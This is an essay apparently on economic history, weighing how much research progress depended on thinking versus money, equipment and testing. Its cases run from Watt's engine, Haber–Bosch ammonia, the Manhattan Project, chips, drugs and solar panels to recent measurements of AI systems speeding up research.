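| The idea to a working engine on sale, 1765–1776 | 11 years | Boulton's capital and Wilkinson's boring machine |
| Watt's engine to steady gains in Cornwall, 1776–1811 | 35 years | Expiry of the patent and published comparisons |

No single input accounts for more than one or two rows. The Cornish row is especially hard to explain simply, because the engineers had ideas throughout. From 1776 to 1800 they lacked the legal right to use some of them, and until 1811 they had no good way of learning which ones worked.

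### An engine that helped to fuel itself

Steam engines drained the coal mines that supplied their fuel, and this feedback could have produced explosive growth. If an engine burned 5 tons of coal for every 100 tons it saved from flooding, the coal from one engine could have fuelled 20 engines, and the coal from those could have fuelled 400. Engines also blew air into the furnaces that made iron for new cylinders. Yet British coal output rose from about 3 million tons in 1700 to about 15 million in 1800, or 1.6 per cent a year.

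Fuel clearly did not limit the number of engines. Owners also needed money for an engine, mechanics who could erect it, deeper shafts, and buyers for the extra coal. The feedback between engines and coal was real and, in theory, strong, but each round required all of these other inputs, and they set its speed. Nicholas Crafts, an economic historian, estimated in 2004 that steam added little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a century after Watt's invention.

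### Place, timing and pace

Prices explain where new machines came into use better than they explain anything else. If French spinners worked part-time, prices explain why the spinning jenny went unused in France even though French officials knew about it. They also explain why the first steam engines were built on coalfields. Skill explains location about as well. It helps explain why machines cost less in England, and within England it predicts which counties industrialised, while high wages and coal do not. The two explanations are less opposed than their proponents suggest, because a good supply of mechanics lowers the price of capital, and Allen's ratio compares wages with that price.

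Neither high wages nor science convincingly explains when these inventions appeared. English wages were already high relative to the cost of capital decades before the jenny, and a Lancashire carpenter in 1700 could have understood Hargreaves's whole design. Science puts the earliest possible date for the steam engine around 1650, but sets no useful limit for the jenny. How long an invention took once it was possible seems to have depended a good deal on luck and on how many people were trying, which varied with the size of the cotton and coal trades. More thinkers would probably have produced the jenny and the condenser earlier, perhaps by decades.

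The engine's own history explains the pace of progress better than either account does. After Watt had his idea, a shortage of cash and accurate tools, a patent, and the lack of public reports on engine performance slowed development for 46 years. The mills and mines that used the engine took even longer to build. More thinking could have shortened some of this delay, since the boring machine and Lean's reports were both clever ideas, but it could not have supplied Boulton's money or the skilled workers who bored and fitted the metal.

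## Project and cost records: what was spent on thinking and what on building and testing

Historians can say what ended each delay in the steam engine's development, but they know much less about how much was spent on thinking and how much on building and testing. Twentieth-century firms and governments kept budgets that at least roughly separate the two. The dates of the same projects show which step took longest, and it was not always the most expensive one.

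### What American firms spend research money on

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), an American government agency, asks firms each year what they spent on research and development. In 2023 companies paid $681 billion for research in the United States, whether they did it themselves or hired others. The table groups the figures from NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*.

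| Type of cost | $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 339 | 50% |
| Stock-based pay | 83 | 12% |
| Temporary staff | 28 | 4% |
| Materials and supplies | 37 | 5% |
| Equipment, rented facilities and depreciation | 46 | 7% |
| Research bought from or shared with others | 45 | 7% |
| Royalties, services and all other costs | 102 | 15% |

Staff account for 66 per cent of the cost, close to the two thirds that Benjamin Jones used in his model of a laboratory. Materials, equipment and buildings account for 12 per cent.

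Staff costs overstate spending on thinking, because some staff do other work. Of the 2.1 million people these firms employ on research in the United States, 1.4 million are researchers, 0.5 million are technicians and the rest are support staff. If everyone earned the same, researchers' pay would be about 45 per cent of spending. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since researchers tend to earn more than technicians, but some of their pay is for time spent running experiments.

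The share of research costs spent on pay depends on the field. Among firms with one to nine employees, it was 56 per cent overall in 2023 and 49 per cent in manufacturing, according to NCSES's *Microbusinesses Performed $5.9 Billion of R&D in the United States in 2023*. A companion table, NCSES's *Domestic R&D costs, by selected industry and type of cost*, gives 76 per cent for computer systems design and 39 per cent for scientific research services. About 45 per cent of the research that companies of all sizes pay for and do themselves is now on software, which needs little besides people and computers. A chemical company in 1910 probably spent a larger share of its research budget on apparatus.

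Research budgets also count only the depreciation of long-lived laboratory equipment, not its purchase, according to NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development (BERD) Survey 2022* (2024). Replacing depreciation with the $38 billion that firms paid for such assets in 2023 raises the physical share only from 12 to about 14 per cent.

The larger omission is spending on production plant. The same firms spent $910 billion on long-lived assets in the United States, and research assets were 4 per cent of that. The first factory to make a new product is counted in the other 96 per cent, along with lorries, offices and replacements for old machines. NCSES also tells firms to leave out prospecting for natural resources and routine product testing, unless the testing is an integral part of a research project. Measuring what an invention cost up to its first plant therefore requires following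 individual projects.

### Ammonia: one good demonstration and four years of engineering

Plants need nitrogen, and farmers in 1900 got much of their nitrogen fertiliser from Chilean deposits that chemists expected to run out. Air is mostly nitrogen, but nitrogen molecules are hard to split. Heat makes nitrogen react with hydrogen to form ammonia, but it also breaks the ammonia up again. In 1905 the German chemist Fritz Haber found that at about 1,000 °C and ordinary pressure, only about one part in 10,000 of the gas became ammonia.

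Haber knew from theory that he could get more ammonia in two ways. Four molecules of gas turn into two when ammonia forms, so high pressure favours ammonia. A catalyst, which speeds up a reaction without being used up, would let him work at a lower temperature, where less ammonia breaks up. Haber and his English assistant Robert Le Rossignol built an apparatus that worked at nearly 200 times atmospheric pressure, with the rare metal osmium as the catalyst. On 2 July 1909 they showed it to the chemical company BASF, and it made about 2 kilograms of ammonia a day.

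BASF could not build an industry on osmium, since the world's stock was only about 100 kilograms. Alwin Mittasch, a BASF chemist, set up rows of small reactors that each held about two grams of catalyst, and by early 1912 his team had run about 6,500 tests on some 2,500 materials. Within months of starting, the team found its decisive lead, an iron ore from northern Sweden that worked far better than pure iron. The ore worked better because of its impurities, and the team used most of the remaining tests to find the best ones to add.

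Carl Bosch, who led the project, had more trouble with the reactor. His first large steel tubes burst after about 80 hours, because hot hydrogen reacted with the carbon that makes steel strong. In 1911 he used a lining of soft iron, which contains little carbon, to hold the hot gas, and a steel jacket around it to take the pressure. Small holes in the jacket let out any hydrogen that leaked through the lining. BASF also had to develop compressors, valves and a cheap supply of pure hydrogen.

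The first plant, at Oppau, started up in September 1913. It was designed to make about 30 tonnes of ammonia a day, 15,000 times the output of Haber's apparatus. Scaling up had taken four years and two months, about as long as Haber's own work, which began in 1905.

More thinking might have produced Bosch's lining sooner, since it was a clever idea that needed no new material. But his engineers learned why the tubes failed by cutting up burst ones, which had to be built first. More thinking would have helped even less with the catalyst, because no theory in 1909 could predict which impurities would improve it. Most ammonia plants still use a close relative of Mittasch's iron catalyst. More small test reactors would have shortened the search for it.

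### The atomic bomb: 4 per cent on design

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, had spent about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, and its accounts show unusually clearly where the money went.

| Part of the project | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly plants to enrich uranium | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, reactors and plants to make plutonium | 390 | 21% |
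| Los Alamos, bomb design and assembly | 74 | 4% |
| Research elsewhere | 70 | 4% |
| Special materials, heavy water and administration | 167 | 9% |

The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding. In June 1944 the project employed about 129,000 people, about 84,500 of them construction workers.

The uranium bomb had to wait for enriched uranium, so a hundred more physicists at Los Alamos would not have made it ready sooner. Los Alamos opened in April 1943 and had a finished design by February 1945. The bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, and the physicists were so sure this would work that they never tested the bomb before using it. But it needed about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, and Oak Ridge did not finish supplying that until late July. The bomb was dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August.

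Design work helped set the date of the plutonium bomb. In 1944 Emilio Segrè's group found that plutonium made in a reactor splits spontaneously so often that a gun-type bomb would blow itself apart before most of the metal had reacted. Earlier samples, made in particle accelerators, had not behaved this way, so physicists could not measure the problem until a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge had made plutonium. Los Alamos then reorganised itself around implosion, a much harder design in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. Hanford began delivering plutonium in February 1945, and the test took place on 16 July. Design and material were ready at nearly the same time, so Los Alamos, which took 4 per cent of the money, affected the date about as much as Hanford, which took 21 per cent.

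The project also built extra plants to make up for missing knowledge. In 1942 nobody could calculate which method of enriching uranium would work on an industrial scale, so the project's leaders paid for more than one. The electromagnetic plant cost $478 million and the gaseous diffusion plant $512 million, each more than six times as much as Los Alamos. If physicists had known in advance that one of them would be enough, the project might have saved the cost of the other. That cost is an upper limit on the saving, because in 1945 engineers ran the plants in series and each made the next more productive.

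At Hanford a similar precaution soon proved useful. The first large reactor shut itself down within hours of reaching high power in September 1944, because xenon, a product of the reaction, was absorbing its neutrons. The physicists had asked for 1,500 fuel channels, but DuPont's engineers, who distrusted the estimate, had built 2,004. Loading fuel into the extra channels overcame the effect of the xenon. Somebody could have predicted this effect by calculation, but the project had overlooked it, and the spare steel and graphite made up for the mistake.

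### Transistors and chips

Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent in 1925 on a device that would control a current in a solid much as a transistor does. Nobody could make it work, partly because the available materials were too impure. Work on radar during the Second World War produced much purer germanium, and in December 1947 John Bardeen and Walter Brattain of Bell Labs used some of it in the first transistor.

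The first transistor was fragile and hard to reproduce, so the next decade's work was mostly on materials and manufacturing. At Bell Labs, Gordon Teal grew large single crystals, and William Pfann invented zone refining. Pfann passed a narrow molten band along a germanium bar, and because most impurities dissolve more readily in the liquid, the band carried them to one end. Repeated passes left less than one foreign atom in ten billion. Engineers then learned to print transistors onto flat silicon, and in 1958 and 1959 Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce independently showed how to put a whole circuit on one piece of semiconductor. The idea of the integrated circuit came about 11 years after the transistor, but within months of the process that made it practical.

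Early integrated circuits cost far more than separate transistors, and ordinary customers had no reason to buy them. The American government bought them, mainly for missiles and the computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft.

| Year | Average price of an integrated circuit | Government share of American output |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50.00 | 100% |
| 1964 | $18.50 | 85% |
| 1966 | $5.05 | 53% |
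| 1968 | $2.33 | 37% |

Sales rose from about $4 million to $312 million in these six years, so the number of chips sold grew from roughly 80,000 to more than 130 million. Firms needed practice in making chips with fewer faults, not new ideas about what a circuit was, and military orders paid for that practice at prices no radio manufacturer would have accepted.

Research and factories then both became more expensive. A chip factory cost several million dollars around 1970, and the most advanced ones now cost about $20 billion. The number of researchers also rose, but much more slowly. In the 1960s, engineers cut circuit patterns by hand from sheets of coloured film at several hundred times their final size, and Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had only about 2,300 transistors. From 1973 they could use SPICE, a program from the University of California, Berkeley, to calculate how a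 circuit would behave before anyone made it. Each generation of chips ran the programs used to design the next, and design would have become impossible without this help. But designers still had to wait for factories that could make the new chips.

### Drugs: short designs and long trials

A drug company looks for a compound that affects a disease, tests it in cells and animals, and then runs clinical trials. Phase I checks safety in a few dozen people, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it on hundreds or thousands of people. In 2016, Joseph DiMasi and colleagues at Tufts University estimated what American companies spend on each stage for every drug that reaches the market, including spending on drugs that failed.

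| | Before clinical trials | Clinical trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cash spent, $ million (2013 prices) | 430 | 965 |
| Same, with the cost of waiting for a return | 1,098 | 1,460 |
| Time | 31 months | 97 months, including approval |

Early work on a new drug takes 31 per cent of the cash spent. Its share rises to 43 per cent after DiMasi and colleagues add a 10.5 per cent yearly return on the money, because companies pay for early work years before they can sell anything. Companies supplied these figures in confidence, and other estimates of the total cost are lower. Much of the early spending also goes on chemicals, instruments and animals, so the share spent on thinking is smaller.

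Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine is the extreme case, with design taking two days out of more than eleven months. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a design by 13 January. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, and American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December.

But the designers could finish in two days because researchers had already spent years on related viruses. They had learned that two small changes to the virus's surface protein hold it in the shape that the immune system needs to recognise. That earlier thinking, which a timeline of 2020 leaves out, probably helps to explain why the first design worked when most drug candidates fail. In American trials from 2011 to 2020, the success rates were 52 per cent in Phase I, 29 per cent in Phase II, 58 per cent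 in Phase III and 91 per cent at approval, so about one drug in 13 (7.9 per cent) passed all four stages.

### Why solar panels and batteries became cheap

Budgets record spending. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by Jessika Trancik has worked backwards from results instead, by splitting the fall in a product's cost among the changes that caused it. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, started from an equation for the cost of a solar panel, which in simplified form is

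cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) / (power of panel × yield)

where yield is the fraction of panels without faults, and plant costs include labour, electricity and depreciation. Silicon costs depend on the price of silicon and the amount in each panel. Plant costs per panel fall as factories grow, by about 17 per cent for each doubling in size.

When several things change at once, it is not obvious how much each contributed. Suppose the silicon in a panel costs $8 per watt, and then its price and the amount used both halve, so the cost falls to $2. If the price had halved first, that change would have saved $4 and the cut in quantity only $2, and in the other order the figures would be reversed. Kavlak and colleagues avoid the problem with logarithms:

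contribution of a change = C × ln(its effect on cost, as a ratio)

where C is a kind of average of the old and new costs, (new − old) / (ln new − ln old). In the example C is 4.33 and each change multiplies the cost by 0.5, so each one contributes 4.33 × ln 0.5, a saving of $3.

They applied this to a fall from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, all in 2015 dollars.

| Share of the fall in cost | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
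|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient panels | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Less silicon in each panel | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers (slices of silicon) | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Cheaper silicon | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Cheaper other materials | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Larger plants | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Fewer faulty panels | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other plant costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

Kavlak and colleagues attribute the first three rows to research, the gain from larger plants to economies of scale, and most of the reduction in faults to learning on the factory floor. The first three rows add up to 50 per cent of the fall in cost before 2001 and 36 per cent afterwards, without counting any research behind cheaper materials.

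Research looks more important in the last column because that column measures the fall in cost in dollars, and 89 per cent of that fall came before 2001. Proportional falls also matter to buyers, and the 3.8-fold fall after 2001 did more to make solar power competitive than its share of the dollars suggests. If each period is weighted by its proportional fall in cost, larger plants and more efficient panels each account for roughly a fifth of the fall over the whole period.

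The shares also depend on the cost equation. Kavlak and colleagues attribute 8 per cent of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2001 to plant size, and they compare this with 46 per cent in an earlier study by Gregory Nemet. Nemet assumed that all costs fall as plants grow, while Kavlak and colleagues assume this only for costs other than materials. Their assumption seems more realistic, since a large factory needs as much glass per panel as a small one, but it could miss some savings from buying glass in bulk.

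*Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) applies the same method to cylindrical battery cells, whose cost fell from about $810 to $210 per kilowatt-hour between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. It attributes 54 per cent of the fall to research, 30 per cent to economies of scale, 2 per cent to learning on the factory floor and 14 per cent to other causes. The largest single change was an increase in the charge held by a cell of the same size, from 1.7 to 3.1 ampere-hours. Cheaper materials accounted for 39 per cent of the fall, though part of that came from research into cathodes that needed less cobalt.

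These figures depend on how Ziegler and colleagues classify savings from cheaper materials. They could not tell whether cathode materials became cheaper because of research, larger orders or falling metal prices, so they assigned a third of the saving to each. When they assigned all of it to a single cause instead, research was still the largest contributor in almost every combination. The contribution from plant size and related costs is much less certain, ranging from 1 to 26 per cent.

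Neither study measures the contribution of thinking, because both define research as any change that needed a laboratory or non-routine production, which includes building test cells and running pilot production lines. Chemistry and materials science accounted for about half of the saving in batteries, and battery chemists find out whether a new cathode works by making one. The 2 per cent attributed to learning is low because the same definition counts most of what firms learned on experimental lines as research.

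Many of the ideas came from outside the solar industry. Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues (2025), in *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs*, linked innovations to the variables in a cost equation and, according to Euronews (2025), counted 81 since 1970. One was wire-sawing, which cuts blocks of silicon into thinner wafers and wastes less. MIT's *Surprisingly diverse innovations led to dramatically cheaper solar panels* (2025) stresses how often the key innovations began in other industries, and Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues single out semiconductors and electronics. Panel makers built early panels from wafers that chip makers had rejected as too impure. Solar firms' own research budgets therefore understate how much thought went into their product, because chip makers had paid for a good part of it.

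Markets also helped lower the cost of solar power. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik argue that policies to promote solar power cut costs mainly by encouraging firms to do their own research and build larger plants. In 1975 Paul Maycock, an American official, drew a graph showing that costs fell as manufacturers made more panels, according to Science|Business' *How cheap solar power could have arrived decades ago*. Doyne Farmer, an economist at Oxford, says in the same article that governments could have spotted the trend in 1970 and bought more panels to speed it up. Those purchases would probably have brought larger plants sooner, since a typical plant made only about 1 megawatt of panels a year in 1980, compared with 1,000 in 2012. Their effect on the research that contributed most to falling costs before 2001 is less clear, and some of the necessary tools did not yet exist in the chip industry.

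### When better thinking saved trials and plant

Los Alamos took 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's spending, and making its work free would have saved the country 4 per cent. It does not follow that better work there could have saved only 4 per cent. The price of thought and its quality have different effects on a project that tries many candidates:

cost per success = (thinking + testing, per candidate) / success rate

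Suppose each candidate costs $10 million in thinking and $90 million in testing, and one in ten succeeds. Each success then costs $1,000 million. If thinking of the same quality were free, each success would cost $900 million. If better thinking doubled the success rate, each would cost $500 million, or $550 million if the better thinking cost twice as much. As with the simulated cells in the battery laboratory, the saving depends on how far thinking can raise the success rate.

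In drug development, better evidence about which drugs to test has sometimes reduced the testing needed for each approval. If 58 per cent of drugs passed Phase II instead of 29, companies would need to start trials on about six drugs for each approval instead of 13. Eric Minikel and colleagues reported in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from clinical trials to approval if human genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. Around 2011, AstraZeneca began asking for stronger evidence that each drug would hit the right target in the right patients. It reported that the share of its candidates that got through Phase III rose from 4 per cent in 2005–10 to 19 per cent in 2012–16. Part of that rise was presumably recovery from an unusually bad period, but a nearly fivefold increase is hard to explain by luck alone.

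Over a longer period, the record is much worse. Jack Scannell and colleagues showed in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over the same period, chemists learned to make and screen compounds far faster, and biologists learned to read DNA far more cheaply. Stricter regulation explains some of the decline. Scannell also blamed the tests used to choose candidates, since a drug that helps mice recover from an artificial version of a disease may not help patients. He and Jim Bosley later calculated with a model that a small improvement in how well such tests predict patients' results can be worth as much as screening ten or even a hundred times as many compounds. By that account, companies had plenty of ideas but lacked a reliable way to reject bad ones before a trial.

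For decades, chip designers have known the equations for a transistor well enough to simulate a whole circuit reliably, and nobody would now make a large chip without doing so. Yet in a 2024 survey for the engineering company Siemens, only about one project in seven made a chip that worked well enough on the first attempt to need no second. Simulation reduced the number of expensive trials to a few but seldom to one, partly because designers used the savings to attempt more complicated chips.

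Thought seems to have replaced trials most completely where people already had an accurate theory of what they were building. The gun-type bomb needed no test because physicists could calculate how the neutrons would multiply, and because of Haber's theory, BASF did not need to search at ordinary pressure. No such theory existed for catalysts or diseases, and testing remained the larger cost in those fields however able the researchers were. In growth-model terms, the elasticity of substitution between thought and physical inputs was probably higher for circuits than for catalysts, so a single figure for all research would be misleading for both.

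These are famous projects that succeeded, and a fair count would include projects in which confident calculation led to an expensive failure. They also make thinking look less dependent on equipment than it was. In each case, people had paid for experiments before thinking could replace any. The physicists' calculations for the uranium bomb relied on measurements from accelerators, the simulation programs rely on measurements of test chips, and the genetic evidence about drugs came from sequencing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people.

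## Measurements of automated mental work, from computers to AI research

The physicists who worked out how neutrons would multiply in the uranium bomb relied on rooms of people, called "computers", who used desk calculators. Electronic machines soon took over that work and have since made it almost free. Calculation provides the longest record of machines doing part of the thinking in research. AI systems have recently taken on other parts, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, writing software and running experiments on AI itself.

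### Nearly free calculation

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, estimated in 2007 that computing performance had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since people calculated by hand. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) he tested whether economic growth had begun to speed up as a result. In his model, growth accelerates if information can replace other inputs easily enough (an elasticity of substitution above one), because computers then take over a growing share of production. National statistics should show signs of this well in advance, such as faster productivity growth, a rising share of income going to capital, and a rising share of information equipment in that capital. Nordhaus found that most of the signs were missing and concluded that an acceleration was not near.

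The result is good evidence that making one kind of thinking free is not enough to speed up a whole economy, but weaker evidence about the effects of automating all thinking.

Cheap calculation mattered much more in fields that could use a lot of it. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso found that growth in computing power explained between 49 and 94 per cent of the improvement in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. But steady improvement took exponential growth in computing. For example, if ten times as much computing let forecasters see half a day further ahead, a hundred times as much would let them see one day further, and a thousand times as much a day and a half.

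Calculation clearly limited progress in these fields, whether one counts it as cognitive labour or as a machine's service. But the estimates rely on computing and performance rising together over decades when programmers were also improving their methods, so some of the gains attributed to computing probably came from the programmers' work.

### A thousand times as many protein structures

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment, with X-rays or an electron microscope, can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, an AI system that Google DeepMind released in 2021, predicts the shape from the order of the molecules in the chain. By mid-2022 DeepMind had published more than 200 million predicted structures, about a thousand times as many as experimenters had ever determined.

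Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared some of AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data in 2023. Many matched closely, but others were wrong in their overall shape or in their details, including some with very high confidence scores. The predictions also leave out the small molecules that bind to a protein, which drug designers often want to know about. Terwilliger's team recommended treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses.

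The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, estimated in 2025 that scientists using AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 per cent more novel experimental structures, though productive laboratories may have been quicker to adopt it. Experimenters worldwide still determine roughly 15,000 structures a year, not far above the rate before 2021. A thousandfold increase in one product of mental work therefore brought at most a modest rise in the number of experiments. But this count omits much of the benefit, because a good prediction often makes the experiment unnecessary.

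AlphaFold depended heavily on past experiments. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had spent half a century determining. Few other fields have a comparable public collection of results.

### More code than software

Programming is the largest kind of mental work that AI has partly automated. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in 2026 that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads.

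Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what could cause such a gap. Suppose that programmers write code 2.8 times as fast, and that every release needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If coding previously took 36 per cent of the time, releases rise by 30 per cent, since 1/(0.64 + 0.36/2.8) is 1.3. The other 64 per cent would be tasks such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing, most of which are also mental work. The flat downloads suggest that demand was also a limit, because users have limited time for new software.

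Comparisons like this one can mislead because people choose whether to use AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to one of two Anthropic models. They all had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. This was a small pilot on a task with a clear numerical goal, and it can't show how either group compares with people working without AI.

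### What modern AI would have cost in 1946

Research on AI needs only people, data and computers, so it is fairly easy to separate the effect of ideas from that of machines. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues that the limits of computers held AI back. Many of the ideas were old. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 how to predict the next piece of an English text from the preceding ones. Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, an artificial neuron, in 1957 and was discussing networks with many layers by 1962. Several people discovered backpropagation, the method that trains such networks, before AI researchers adopted it in the mid-1980s.

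MIT FutureTech then estimated what a modern training run would cost on older machines. It assumed that training a leading model takes 10^26 calculations, and divided the cost of buying and powering each machine by the number of calculations it could do in its lifetime.

| Year | Machine | Cost of 10^26 calculations, in today's dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | ENIAC | $9,000,000,000 trillion |
| 2012 | Titan, a supercomputer | $12 billion |
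| 2026 | Rented Nvidia H100 chips | $105 million |

The 1946 figure is about 70 million times the world's current annual output. A single ENIAC would have needed about six quadrillion years. Better ideas could not have closed this gap, especially since the calculation already assumes Shannon had today's methods.

The cost fell about 750 billion-fold between 1946 and 2012. MIT FutureTech reports a 719 trillion-fold fall, about a thousand times too large by its own dollar figures. It also says hardware improved almost 2,000 times as much as investment grew over this period, but the same correction reduces this to about twice as much. Its point about 1946 does not depend on either figure.

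Computing power was a weaker limit in the years just before 2012. The cost of calculation fell 750 billion-fold over 66 years, so a dollar bought about 50 per cent more calculation each year. At that rate, 10^26 calculations would have cost around $1 trillion in 2001. But a model needing a thousandth as many, about a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, would have cost about $1 billion in 2001 and $12 million in 2012. A government could have afforded that. Computing power was therefore a firm limit until about 2000, while the later delay came partly from missing ideas, too little text to train on, and the lack of a reason to spend $1 billion on a language model.

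MIT FutureTech replies that the ideas and the text would also have come sooner if computers had been cheaper. Good results would have shown which lines of research were promising and drawn people into them, and large collections of digital text exist only because millions of people own computers. The cost of computers probably delayed the ideas in this way, although nobody can say by how many years.

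### Two answers from the same four companies

*Economic Impacts of AI-Augmented R&D* (2022), by Tamay Besiroglu, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Neil Thompson, gives an early estimate of how much AI research depends on computing. They estimated a research production function for two computer vision tasks and found that AI research used notably more capital relative to labour than ordinary research does. They thought this could speed up growth, since a country can add computers faster than it can train scientists. Their finding is about how much each input contributes, so it doesn't show how well one can replace the other.

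Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate that directly. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations of a company in a year. Their method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute. Then

ln(compute per worker) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

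where σ is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to compute and companies respond by using 28 per cent more compute per worker, σ is about 2.6. If they keep the mix the same, σ is zero.

Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of this equation. In the first, research uses raw compute, measured in calculations. In the second, it uses experiments close to the size of the best current models, so a given amount of compute allows fewer experiments as those models grow. The estimate of σ is 2.58 for raw compute, which means thinking can easily replace compute, and −0.10 for large experiments. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

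An invented company shows how the same records can give both answers.

| | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 100 | none |
| Spending on researchers | $50 million | $50 million | none |
| Spending on research compute | $50 million | $500 million | 10 times |
| Price of a calculation (earlier year = 1) | 1 | 0.1 | a tenth |
| Calculations | 1 | 100 | 100 times |
| Size of the best model | 1 | 100 | 100 times |
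| Experiments at that size | 1 | 1 | none |
| Price of one such experiment | 1 | 10 | 10 times |

If compute is measured in calculations, it became ten times cheaper relative to researchers, and the company used 100 times as much per researcher. Since 10² is 100, σ is 2. If compute is measured in experiments, it became ten times more expensive relative to researchers, and the company ran the same number of experiments per researcher, so σ is 0. The company spent more on compute in both cases. This looks like a choice to substitute compute for researchers if compute was getting cheaper, but like a necessity if compute was getting more expensive.

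Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute each company used for research, so they relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption makes the number of large experiments in their data constant, and they acknowledge that it could make their estimate for large experiments badly wrong. Their staff numbers also include sales and operations.

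The estimate for raw compute is also uncertain. It falls to 1.49 when the data are limited to the years from 2020, and to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated differently. The 0.89 is just below one, and below one there is a ceiling on what unlimited thought can achieve. I would take very little from the 2.58 or the −0.10 alone. The paper is more useful for showing that the answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

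### The NanoGPT speed record

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026) classified the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Small or moderate improvements account for about 21-fold of the 31-fold gain. Methods that contestants imported from elsewhere contributed much more than those they invented.

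One of the inventions was Muon, a new way of adjusting the model during training, which developers later used in the far larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. In that case, a small experiment was clearly enough. But METR also cites work finding that the largest gains in AI came from methods whose benefits grow with scale, and contestants training a tiny model could easily miss those.

METR (2026) later estimated the cost of progress on the speedrun. Two leading contestants said they spent about 24 hours on a typical record, mostly on ideas that failed, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Each contestant had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute for all their records together, about the value of their labour on a single record. METR estimated that a 1 per cent gain took roughly 16 hours of labour, worth $2,500.

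METR then gave AI agents up to $10,000 each to improve a record from March 2026. It calculated that an agent and a person would achieve the same gain at a budget of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model, and that the person would do better at any larger budget. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did best, gaining about 1.5 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent. The contest's maintainer would have accepted a little over half of these gains and described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs".

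Most agents spent 70 to 90 per cent of their budgets on experiments, because their thinking is cheap. The growth models predict this pattern when one input becomes cheap. METR's set-up probably exaggerated the share, since it gave each agent constant access to 32 chips, which the agents used wastefully.

The dollar figures depend on a rough estimate of what people's time is worth. If a 1 per cent gain cost people $1,000 instead of $2,500, the budget at which Opus 4.8 matches them would fall from $3,300 to $120. If it cost $10,000, the budget would rise to $14,400.

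According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which came out later. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* tested 18 models on a version of the contest limited to Muon-like methods of adjusting the model. Fable 5 closed about 82 per cent of the gap to the human record in nearly nine days of work, and Opus 4.8 closed 39 per cent.

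### Faster thinking and better judgement

AI agents spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. In a four-day project described in *Athanor* (2026), agents that ran experiments on training language models spent 3.6 per cent of their time reasoning and 87 per cent waiting. Instant reasoning would have shortened the project by less than 4 per cent. The chips cost about $10,800 and the agents' reasoning $1,074. An agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) spent about 90 per cent of its ten weeks of work on training runs and queues.

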